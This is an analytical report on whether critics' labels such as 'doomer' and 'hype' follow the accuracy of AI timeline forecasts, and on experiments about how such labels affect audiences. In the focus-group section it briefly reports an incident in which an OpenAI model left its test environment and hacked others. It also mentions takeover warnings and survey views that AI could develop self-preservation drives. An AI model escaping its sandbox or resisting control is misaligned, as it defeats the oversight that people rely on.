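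The tournament's eventual scores may depend much more on the outcome than on the group. For example, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and experts at 9%. Both groups will score almost perfectly if he doesn't (Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0081) and very poorly if he does (0.98 and 0.83).

No forecast of an AI catastrophe has come true, but none of the scorecards shows that any such forecast was wrong. One of the most urgent is Paul Christiano's warning in November 2026, reported by Mowshowitz, that AI might take over within six to twelve months.

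The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. When it sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate. These results therefore give other people little basis for choosing whose long-term estimates to defer to.

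## Whether the labels followed accuracy or the speaker

Five documented cases only partly support the idea that critics applied these labels based on how accurate forecasters had been. Critics sometimes called a forecast "hype" after its date had passed, and one writer who had planned to laugh at a forecast reconsidered when it started to come true. But the people called "doomer" or "doomsayer" had made forecasts that nobody could check yet.

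### Three tests and a third explanation

The most direct test is to compare the same forecast from different speakers, like Dana Reyes and the company head in the invented newspaper column. If only one of them gets a label, the date they forecast can't be the reason.

Forecasters also change their minds, so a reader can compare the labels a critic gives the same person for different forecasts. A critic who thinks 2027 is absurdly early should object less when the forecaster moves to 2030. If the critic keeps using the same word, the label probably describes the person rather than the forecast.

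One can also compare what critics wrote before and after a forecast's date. A critic who called a forecast hype because they thought it was exaggerated should drop the word if the forecast comes true, or at least admit that it came true late.

Besides accuracy and identity, a label could depend on the policies a forecaster supports. A critic might call anyone who wants a pause or a licensing law a doomer, whatever that person predicts. Policy views are hard to separate from identity, because people at AI safety nonprofits mostly want more regulation and investors mostly want less. People with an unusual combination of views, such as someone who doubts fast progress but still wants strict rules, can help distinguish the two.

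The five cases were chosen because someone in each used one of these labels or objected to it, so they can show that a pattern occurs, but not how often.

### Similar forecasts, different names

In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind called AGI "plausible" by 2030 and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to surpass people "in almost everything" within two to three years. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI that month was 2028, close to Amodei's, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

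Writers gave Amodei and Kokotajlo opposite labels. A September 2025 article, *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said That*, referred to "AI boosters like Amodei". In January 2026, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* introduced Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer".

Amodei also warns of disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, close to Elon Musk's 20% and Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%. But Kokotajlo is best known for a story in which AI kills everyone, and Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so the two writers were reacting to different things the men had done. Comparing the two cases gives good evidence that the forecast date did not determine the label, but weaker evidence about what did.

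The 2023 extinction statement allows a closer comparison between speakers, because its signatories all endorsed the same sentence. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, on the misconception that only "a handful of doomers" were worried, and a critic who called the statement "self-serving hype". That criticism makes sense for Sam Altman, who runs an AI company, but not for a retired professor who signed.

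### What David Sacks got right

On August 9, 2025, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the Doomers had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence, and he thought the opposite was happening. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post. Most of the post's specific claims have held up fairly well.

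- Leading models cluster around similar scores. This held. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places.
- Companies keep leapfrogging each other. This held too. Google took first place on the same index on October 28, 2026, with a model open only to selected users, and Anthropic was back in front by mid-November.
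- Models are becoming specialised. This is partly true. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did very differently on Epoch AI's own work despite similar benchmark scores, but both are still general-purpose models.
- Five major American companies compete at the frontier, and none has a monopoly. The second half held. The first is hard to grade because Sacks did not name the five, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, could not tell which ones he meant.
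- Open models provide 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. This was close. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights anyone can download, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). That is about three-quarters of the score.
- Startups will build specialised applications on top of general models. Coding is a big exception. Anthropic's own coding agent was earning over $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
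- People must prompt models heavily and check the output, and AI is "still at zero" in setting its own objectives. The part about prompting is out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that had mostly received a single prompt per problem (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). People still chose the problems, though, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, so the checking still matters.
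- Predictions of apocalyptic job loss are "as overhyped as AGI itself". This has held so far. Lichtenberg pointed to a 140% jump in announced layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of it connected to AI and "technological updates". But mass replacement of workers should make output per hour soar, and it was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026).

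This is a respectable record, better than that of many professional AI forecasters, but in the headline Sacks judged a forecast before it was due. *AI 2027*, the best-known takeoff forecast, put the start of the takeoff about 17 months after he wrote. It also predicted that several companies would be competing in 2025, though it overestimated the leader's advantage. Close competition in August 2025 was therefore weak evidence against it.

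His narrower argument was stronger. He said that companies could not keep leapfrogging each other once one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. This is a good argument that no takeoff had happened yet, but it provides little evidence about 2027, and rankings of public models can't rule out a lead that a company keeps secret.

People who disagree about the takeoff still treat it as an open question. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November 2026 debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who has long expected slower progress. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Even Erdil's estimate is high for a narrative that had supposedly been proved wrong the year before.

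Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic" and could change. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quoted that line near the top and drew a more modest conclusion from the post, that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. The economics blog Marginal Revolution was more even-handed than Sacks because it counted the same evidence against both "destructive" and "utopian" scenarios.

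Sacks named no Doomers, so their forecasting records can't be checked. He praised OpenAI for releasing an open model, although Altman had written that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". Policy may explain why Sacks treated OpenAI and the Doomers differently. He wrote that the most likely AI dystopia was a marriage of corporate and state power, and on that view, people who want governments to supervise AI companies closely are part of the danger.

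### Amodei and 90% of the code

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that it "may" be writing nearly all of it within twelve months. Fortune (2025) called this a "bold prediction" that week, and a photo caption changed his "may" to "will".

Of the five cases, only Amodei's involved a labelled forecast that gave a number and a short deadline and then clearly missed. Six months later The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and the answer began "Grade: F". The article that called Amodei a booster attributed the miss to "AI hype". In October an NPR story, Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), listed his forecast among several "ambitious claims", along with Mark Zuckerberg's guess that AI might do half the development on one Meta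 project within a year.

The most careful grading of Amodei's forecast came from somebody very worried about AI. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably applied the forecast only to Anthropic. A little over seven months after the forecast, AI was writing about 90% of the code on a minority of Anthropic's teams, but about 50% of the code adopted across the company. Amodei had said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this a moment later to "many teams". The writer called his predictions "overly aggressive" and "hype-y", and was more troubled by his failure to admit the miss than by the miss itself.

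The same writer gives a roughly 20% chance that AI takes over the world within ten years. In another post, Redwood Research gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. The writer and Amodei both think that AI could be catastrophic, so this complaint, which is about accuracy and honesty, can't be explained as one camp calling the other's forecasts hype.

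How much should the miss count against Amodei? Redwood Research read him as giving about a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss. The writer had expected a miss and claimed a little over one bit of credit, where one bit means having given the actual outcome twice the probability that the other person gave it. A forecaster who had said 80%, for example, would earn

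log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

Someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the doubter by about 70 to 30. That is a fair reason to trust Amodei less, but dismissing all his other predictions because of it would be an overreaction.

Later coverage of Amodei's forecast is the best available test of whether judgements change with the outcome. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the forecast on its first anniversary in March 2026. The writer had marked the date in a calendar, "suspecting it would make for a laugh today", but concluded that Amodei's main error was being too facile and that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code. That figure was a guess. In October 2026, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* reported that a securities filing by Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's code at over 90%.

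September 2026 was 18 months after the forecast, three times the longest period Amodei had allowed. Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier, since Redwood Research had expected that to take 9 to 15 months. Amodei clearly missed his date for software worldwide.

In one respect, the September 2025 article has proved less accurate than the forecast it mocked, because it stated as fact that AI was not improving coding productivity. AI Futures Project noted in August 2026 that METR has since estimated a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, and that METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Even so, a speedup of 1.2 times is far less than most people would imagine on hearing that AI writes 90% of the code. Redwood Research's writer guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double if AI wrote 90% of the code, since AI makes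 it easy to produce a lot of code that nobody much needs.

### The letter to Ursula von der Leyen

On May 20, 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials negotiating the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year", she said. She argued that a budget should be able to respond fast because nobody can foresee technology seven years ahead. Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes this argument in full, but its title is stronger than her sentence, because AI can approach human reasoning without being human-level.

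The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a freedom-of-information request for her evidence, and the Commission disclosed that she had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. On November 10 the Council published an open letter asking her to withdraw the claim. The letter had 73 signatories at first, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* reports that they came from computer science, cognitive science, psychology, sociology and ethics.

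The letter, excerpted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), calls the executives' remarks "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", which is an objection to the speakers. The signatories also argued that no data supported a date as early as 2026, and on this point they had the stronger case. Remarks by three people who sell AI or the chips it runs on are a poor basis for an official forecast, and the Commission could easily have asked a panel of independent experts.

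A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. That is a retreat from "we expect this to happen already next year", but the weaker claim is correct. Older surveys of AI researchers had put the median date for human-level AI around 2060, and their respondents, like the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, had underestimated AI progress.

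With 2026 nearly over, von der Leyen's statement is still hard to grade because she never defined "approach". In November, an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, taking mathematical reasoning on that problem further than any person had in 167 years. The same month, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task. A reader could fairly cite the first result to call her right or the second to call her wrong.

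Two of the letter's organisers, Shrishak and Birhane, were open about the policies they had in mind. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they objected to a strategy that calls for organisations to consider AI whenever they make a strategic decision, and to a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. These worries are reasonable, but they don't depend on when AI will reason like a person, since a country could run short of electricity whether or not that happens.

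Von der Leyen is also hard to assign to a camp. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, notes that in 2023 she urged AI companies to adopt a code of conduct. The signatories called her statement hype because of its source and what she might do with it, and who she was seems to have mattered little.

### How the press reported Kokotajlo's dates

Kokotajlo has published or recorded his median date for AGI for years, so his forecasts are unusually easy to track. According to AI Futures Project's history, his median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It stayed there until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, before *AI 2027* came out. He then moved it to the end of 2029 in August and to December 2030 in January 2026.

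The last of these moves made the news. A *Guardian* story, which the *Irish Examiner* reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek wrote that he and his collaborators were "backpedaling", and compared the original 2027 date with a new one of about 2034 for superintelligence. His own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since the scenario came out, not the seven years suggested by eWeek's comparison.

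AI Futures Project explained how reporters got larger numbers. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared an old most likely year with a newer forecast that works more like a median. The team's medians were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, so the comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind. The same four papers also treated the default output of the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although that output used his colleague Eli Lifland's estimates. The project admitted it had not made its old medians easy to find, and has since changed the website.

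The forecast dates then moved earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. They changed their forecasts partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo now estimated that the horizons doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again.

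This attracted much less attention. The small news site AI Productivity covered it in *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), which describes the AI Futures Project as a forecasting group led by a former OpenAI researcher and does not mention doom in its opening. National newspapers do not seem to have run a series of stories about it, as they did in January.

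Part of the reason is surely that January's story was better. A man famous for a scenario called *AI 2027* no longer expected it in 2027, while April's news was a quarterly update to a model. But the result is that a newspaper reader could easily have learned that Kokotajlo's dates had slipped and never learned that more than half of the slip had since disappeared. (AGI, as he defines it, moved about a year and a half closer in April.)

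The tone had changed by the autumn, when other people's forecasts were also getting shorter. On November 19, 2026, the military news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), which reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, a forecast attributed in the headline to "experts". A week later, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". These are different outlets from January's, so this is not a clean test of how any one outlet treats a changed forecast. Still, a 2027 date appeared alongside the word "doomsayer" in January and "experts" in November, and the evidence for short timelines had become stronger in between.

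eWeek's story is the most revealing of these, because it praises the accuracy of the man it calls a doomsayer. It credits him with a 2021 blog post that anticipated the explosion of chatbots and an important later technique for improving AI. The label therefore had nothing to do with a bad record. It can't tell us whether identity or policy was responsible, since Kokotajlo still wanted the same precautions after his dates moved.

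### Gary Marcus

Marcus doubts that AGI is near, and eWeek reports that he has dismissed Kokotajlo's grimmer scenarios as speculative fiction that distracts from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. But in June 2026 he objected to the use of "doomerism" as an insult. He was not a doomer by Weiss-Blatt's seven criteria.

Marcus's objection doesn't prove that anybody had called him one, but it makes sense if people apply the word based on policy views. He has argued for stricter regulation of AI since 2023, so a word that discredits people who want regulation can hurt him even though he rejects the forecasts. He also had a good record to defend, since he was confident that AGI would not arrive in 2025.

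### The cases side by side

| Speaker | Claim | Date of claim | Label | Labeller | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed "Doomers" | One AI improves itself and leaves all rivals behind | Before August 2025 | "Doomer" | Sacks | Open; rivals still close |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | "Hype-y" | Redwood Research | Missed; over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 |
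| Von der Leyen | AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 | May 2025 | "AI hype" | 73 scientists | Too vague to grade |
| Kokotajlo | Median for AGI at the end of 2030, earlier again from April 2026 | January 2026 | "Doomsayer" | eWeek | Open |
| Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | "Doomerism", which he rejected as an insult | None identified | Correct |

Accuracy explains the label in the second row well, but it explains the others badly. The scientists' complaint about evidence was sound, but they made it before the forecast date. Sacks and eWeek applied their labels while the forecasts were still unresolved, and eWeek also applied its label to a forecaster whose past work it praised.

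The speakers' policy positions explain their choice of labels better than they first appear to. Sacks and Marcus differ on regulation, and the word "doomer" helps Sacks's case against it. The European scientists opposed public spending on AI, and the word "hype" supported their argument. Redwood Research is the exception, since its writer had no obvious policy reason to embarrass Amodei and said that society was badly underprepared for the risks he warns about.

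### Do the camps exist?

Labels can follow a speaker's identity only if speakers fall into groups, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence that AI experts fall into two. The survey had 111 respondents, mostly academics, and all had graduate training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

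The answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls seeing AI as a "controllable tool" and as an "uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophic risks.

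AI safety researchers stood out from the rest, rating "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" at 1.86 on average, against 3.18 for academics. They were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI (3.57 against 2.40). Short timelines and fear of catastrophe seem to go together in this group, which may be why people so often use one word for both.

Field found clusters of beliefs by checking which answers were correlated, but did not show that people divide into two separate camps. A single spectrum with most respondents near the middle could produce the same correlations. Some of the correlations are also weak. Field counted those as low as 0.25, where one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.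 If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, so they do not fit into just one camp.

The survey also included very few safety researchers. Every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven. Most came through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Those with strong feelings about AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

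Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But scepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, because people who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

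Respondents also read one of four short texts, chosen at random, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. None had a clear effect on their beliefs. When Field asked what was implausible in the reading, several people criticized the reasoning rather than the author. One compared counting orders of magnitude to old arguments that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. Another wrote that trends "cannot be used to predict the future", but extending trends had worked well in the 2022 tournament.

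## What experiments and focus groups show about effects on audiences

Nobody seems to have tested whether readers believe a forecast less when a journalist calls the forecaster a "doomer". A simple test would randomly assign readers to an article containing the word or the same article without it. Searches of the web and research databases turn up no such experiment for "doomer" or "alarmist". An experiment on "hype" would be easier to miss in these searches because so many papers about AI use the word for other reasons.

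Two studies use these labels but did not test how the labels affect audiences. Field gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling among experts, but varied only which text respondents read. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025), in *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, gave 658 Dutch participants different news articles, some of them about generative AI and disinformation, including one the researchers describe as alarmist. They use the word for an article that sounds the alarm, so they tested the effect of alarming coverage, not the effect of calling somebody alarmist. They expected the frightening articles to make readers less certain what was true and lead them back to professional journalism. Instead, readers became no less certain, but trusted journalism less.

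Even if nobody attacks the messenger, a frightening message can make people trust them somewhat less, so an experiment on a label's effect has to compare a labelled warning with an unlabelled one. The available evidence covers how people react to warnings about AI and, separately, how they react to loaded words in other subjects.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Researchers can test columnists' claim that extinction is a distraction, at least for individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The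 researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from AI's present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed.

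| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| How likely they are | 1–10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be | 1–10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only one of these six results suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the fall of 0.42 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the rise of 0.18 was the only result in the table to pass it. The simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. If extinction headlines distract readers at all, the effect seems to be small.

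Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The control group read nothing, which is a slight weakness because part of any difference from it could come from reading anything about AI.

The bigger limitation is that the distraction argument is about institutions as well as individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and says the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry with six staff working on AI may have to choose between two concerns that a reader can easily hold at once. Hoes and Gilardi also call some coverage of extinction "alarmist", but they tested how the coverage affects people, not how the word does.

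### Warnings from executives and experts

If the label "doomer" affects audiences, it presumably does so by changing what they think of the speaker. The effect should then be larger when people are asked to take a warning on trust.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. In July, they heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

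In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model left its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing the future dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering".

This is the AI evidence most closely related to one of the labels, but the connection is weak. "Fearmongering" is the firm's own summary, and the firm quotes no participant using the word. The comparison between the rounds is also uncontrolled. Besides dropping the executives, Engagious replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and started admitting in the script that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and it was looking for a message that would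 build support for safety rules.

Still, the result is plausible. A listener who thinks Altman is advertising has a reason to ignore his warning, but that reason doesn't apply to an event that has already happened. The August groups also brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* without becoming less receptive. These references may have helped people picture an unfamiliar danger, although Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat repeated mentions of such films as a sign of panic.

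In the July findings, participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If this is generally true, critics could persuade the public that the doomers are wrong without reducing support for the rules the doomers want.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four small surveys of about 570 Americans in total. Each person gave a P(doom), read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a P(doom) again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates, although campaigners often use it, most famously in the 2023 extinction statement.

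A commenter on the post offered a good explanation. The argument included an expert estimate of the probability of extinction, such as 5%. Participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so many were already above the experts' figure and may have been reassured by it and lowered their own estimates.

AI Impacts' ranking of arguments is weak evidence. The main survey had 500 participants, or about 45 for each argument. Overall, 20% raised their P(doom) and 15% lowered it. In a group of 45, that is about nine people going up and seven going down, so two or three people changing their minds could reorder the list. AI Impacts had included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their P(doom) from 26%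 to 0%.

The clearest pattern is that estimates tended to fall when each argument came with counterarguments. In those rounds, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, a split that uneven would happen about one time in 80. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. This comparison is again between different rounds, not randomly assigned groups. But if the pattern is real, people who see a warning together with a short rebuttal can end up less worried than they were beforehand. A label is even shorter than a rebuttal and gives no reason, so it is unclear whether it would have the same effect.

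### Extinction is a hard sell without any name-calling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Most of the team work for organisations that want stronger AI regulation, and they accept that extinction is a serious risk, so they had no obvious reason to want this result, although it suits a strategy they go on to recommend.

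Their opinion research points to the same conclusion. In June 2025, they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, yet people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In various polls, around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Few of them seem to have looked into it, because web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

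Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why messages about extinction performed badly in the message test. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They apply the second reason to *AI 2027*, which got plenty of press attention but, they think, seemed unrealistic to readers who had no intuition for the growth it describes. These are reasonable guesses based on research in other areas, but the test can't show which was responsible.

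The public's lack of interest in extinction is therefore poor evidence that labels such as "doomer" weaken warnings. When one fails after a columnist calls it doomerism, a campaigner may blame the columnist, even though the warning would have failed without the label.

### "Conspiracy theory"

Psychologists have tested whether calling a claim a conspiracy theory discredits it, but the equivalent experiment is missing for "hype", "doomer" and "alarmist". Many scholars had assumed that the conspiracy label does discredit claims. *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (Wood, 2016) was the first study to test this, using American participants recruited online.

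In the first experiment, 150 people rated how likely claims were, from speculative ones about secret government terrorism to real episodes such as the CIA's mind-control research. Wood randomly assigned participants to see the claims described as either "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". The speculative claims had an average rating of 2.46 out of 5 in both groups. The real episodes were rated slightly higher when called conspiracy theories (3.34 against 3.23), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

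The people in the first experiment may already have made up their minds, so for the second Wood invented a political scandal in Canada and showed 802 people a mock news article about it. Half saw the headline "Conspiracy Theories Emerge in Wake of Canadian Election Result", and the other half saw the same headline with "Corruption Allegations" in place of "Conspiracy Theories". Average belief in the charges was 4.81 out of 7 with the "conspiracy theories" label and 4.89 without it. The margin of error allows for a drop of up to about 0.23 points, so the label may have lowered belief a little, but not by much.

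Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, got a similar result from 170 people. They also asked whether other people would dismiss the claim or ridicule someone for believing it, and the label made no reliable difference to those answers either. They would probably have missed a small effect with a sample of that size.

Douglas and colleagues then asked whether doubting a claim makes people more likely to call it a conspiracy theory. When a newspaper uses that label and its readers doubt the claim, the label may have caused the doubt. Or the claim may be hard to believe, and the journalist chose the label because of the same doubts. Wood separated these explanations by assigning the label at random, so that nobody's doubts could have influenced it. In their last two studies, Douglas and colleagues instead varied how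 believable the claims were and let participants decide how well the label fitted.

In the last study, for example, some of the 151 participants read that North Korea had hijacked Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, and others read that a black hole had swallowed it. In both versions, the Malaysian government was hiding the truth. Participants thought "conspiracy theory" described the less believable claims better. The difference in believability accounted for about 16% of the variation in how they rated the claims, and 24% in how readily they called a believer a conspiracy theorist. The two explanations for the plane's disappearance differ in more than believability, so the study is less well controlled than Wood's. But in another study, 199 British students also tended to apply the label more to claims they disbelieved, though the correlation was weak.

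These experiments suggest that people mostly use the phrase to express disbelief, and that it does little to create disbelief in others. If "hype" works the same way, a columnist who applies it to a 2027 forecast is expressing an opinion but won't change the minds of readers who disagree.

There is good reason to doubt that this result carries over to "doomer", mainly because "doomer" refers to a person and Wood measured belief in claims. Wood suggested that the conspiracy label might harm conspiracy theorists more than their theories, since films tend to portray conspiracies as exciting and believers as unhinged. Wood's participants also answered anonymously, and people who have to defend an opinion in front of colleagues may care much more about what it is called.

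Readers also seem to apply the conspiracy label without being given it. When Douglas and colleagues checked whether participants remembered which term they had seen, 43 got it wrong, and 42 of those had read "ideas" but remembered "conspiracy theories". Removing them from the analysis did not reveal an effect, but their mistake shows how familiar the phrase is. Someone reading a forecast about software engineers in 2028 is much less likely to think "doomer" unprompted, so a journalist who used the word would be adding something new.

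### "Fake news"

Experiments on "fake news" seem at first to contradict this. In a survey experiment with 1,330 people, Egelhofer, Boyer and colleagues (2022, *Populist attitudes and politicians' disinformation accusations*) found that when a politician accused a news outlet of spreading disinformation, people trusted the outlet less and judged the news story to be less accurate. Their trust in the politician hardly changed.

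But they also tested whether the phrase "fake news" made the accusation more damaging, and it didn't. The charge of spreading false information hurt the outlet however the politician worded it. Wood had compared two names for the same allegations, without adding any charge against the people who made them. So the two sets of results agree better than they first appear to, because the loaded phrase had no detectable effect of its own in either.

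For AI, this suggests separating the word "doomer" from the accusations that often come with it. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that people given this label invent extinction scenarios and ask frightened people for money. That accusation might well lower trust in a forecaster even in an article that never used the word "doomer", which might have no effect on its own.

Linda Bos and colleagues showed 715 people tweets in which a politician shared a news story and discredited it, varying the story's topic and source. Calling the story fake news made little difference overall, but it did make the story less credible to readers whose own position clashed with it. A "doomer" headline might similarly lead people who already dislike the idea of regulating AI to dismiss a forecast they did not want to believe.

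*How Politicians' Attacks on Science Communication Influence Public Perceptions* (Egelhofer, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing attacks on forecasters. Its 548 participants saw a Twitter page for a fictional Austrian politician who shared two news stories about research, one of them on the environmental benefits of electric cars. For one group, the politician added attacks on the scientists, such as "#fakescience" and a remark that it is hardly news that scientists lie. A second group saw the same attacks aimed at journalists, and a third saw no attacks.

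The politician's attacks barely changed most participants' opinions of scientists and journalists. Only participants with strong anti-elitist attitudes believed the research less, and they found the politician more trustworthy and authentic for attacking it. The finding about this group is less certain than the overall result, because Egelhofer had planned for 750 participants and excluded many who failed attention checks. Calling scientists doomers implies bad judgement rather than dishonesty, so it is a milder attack than accusing them of lying and may also have little effect on most people.

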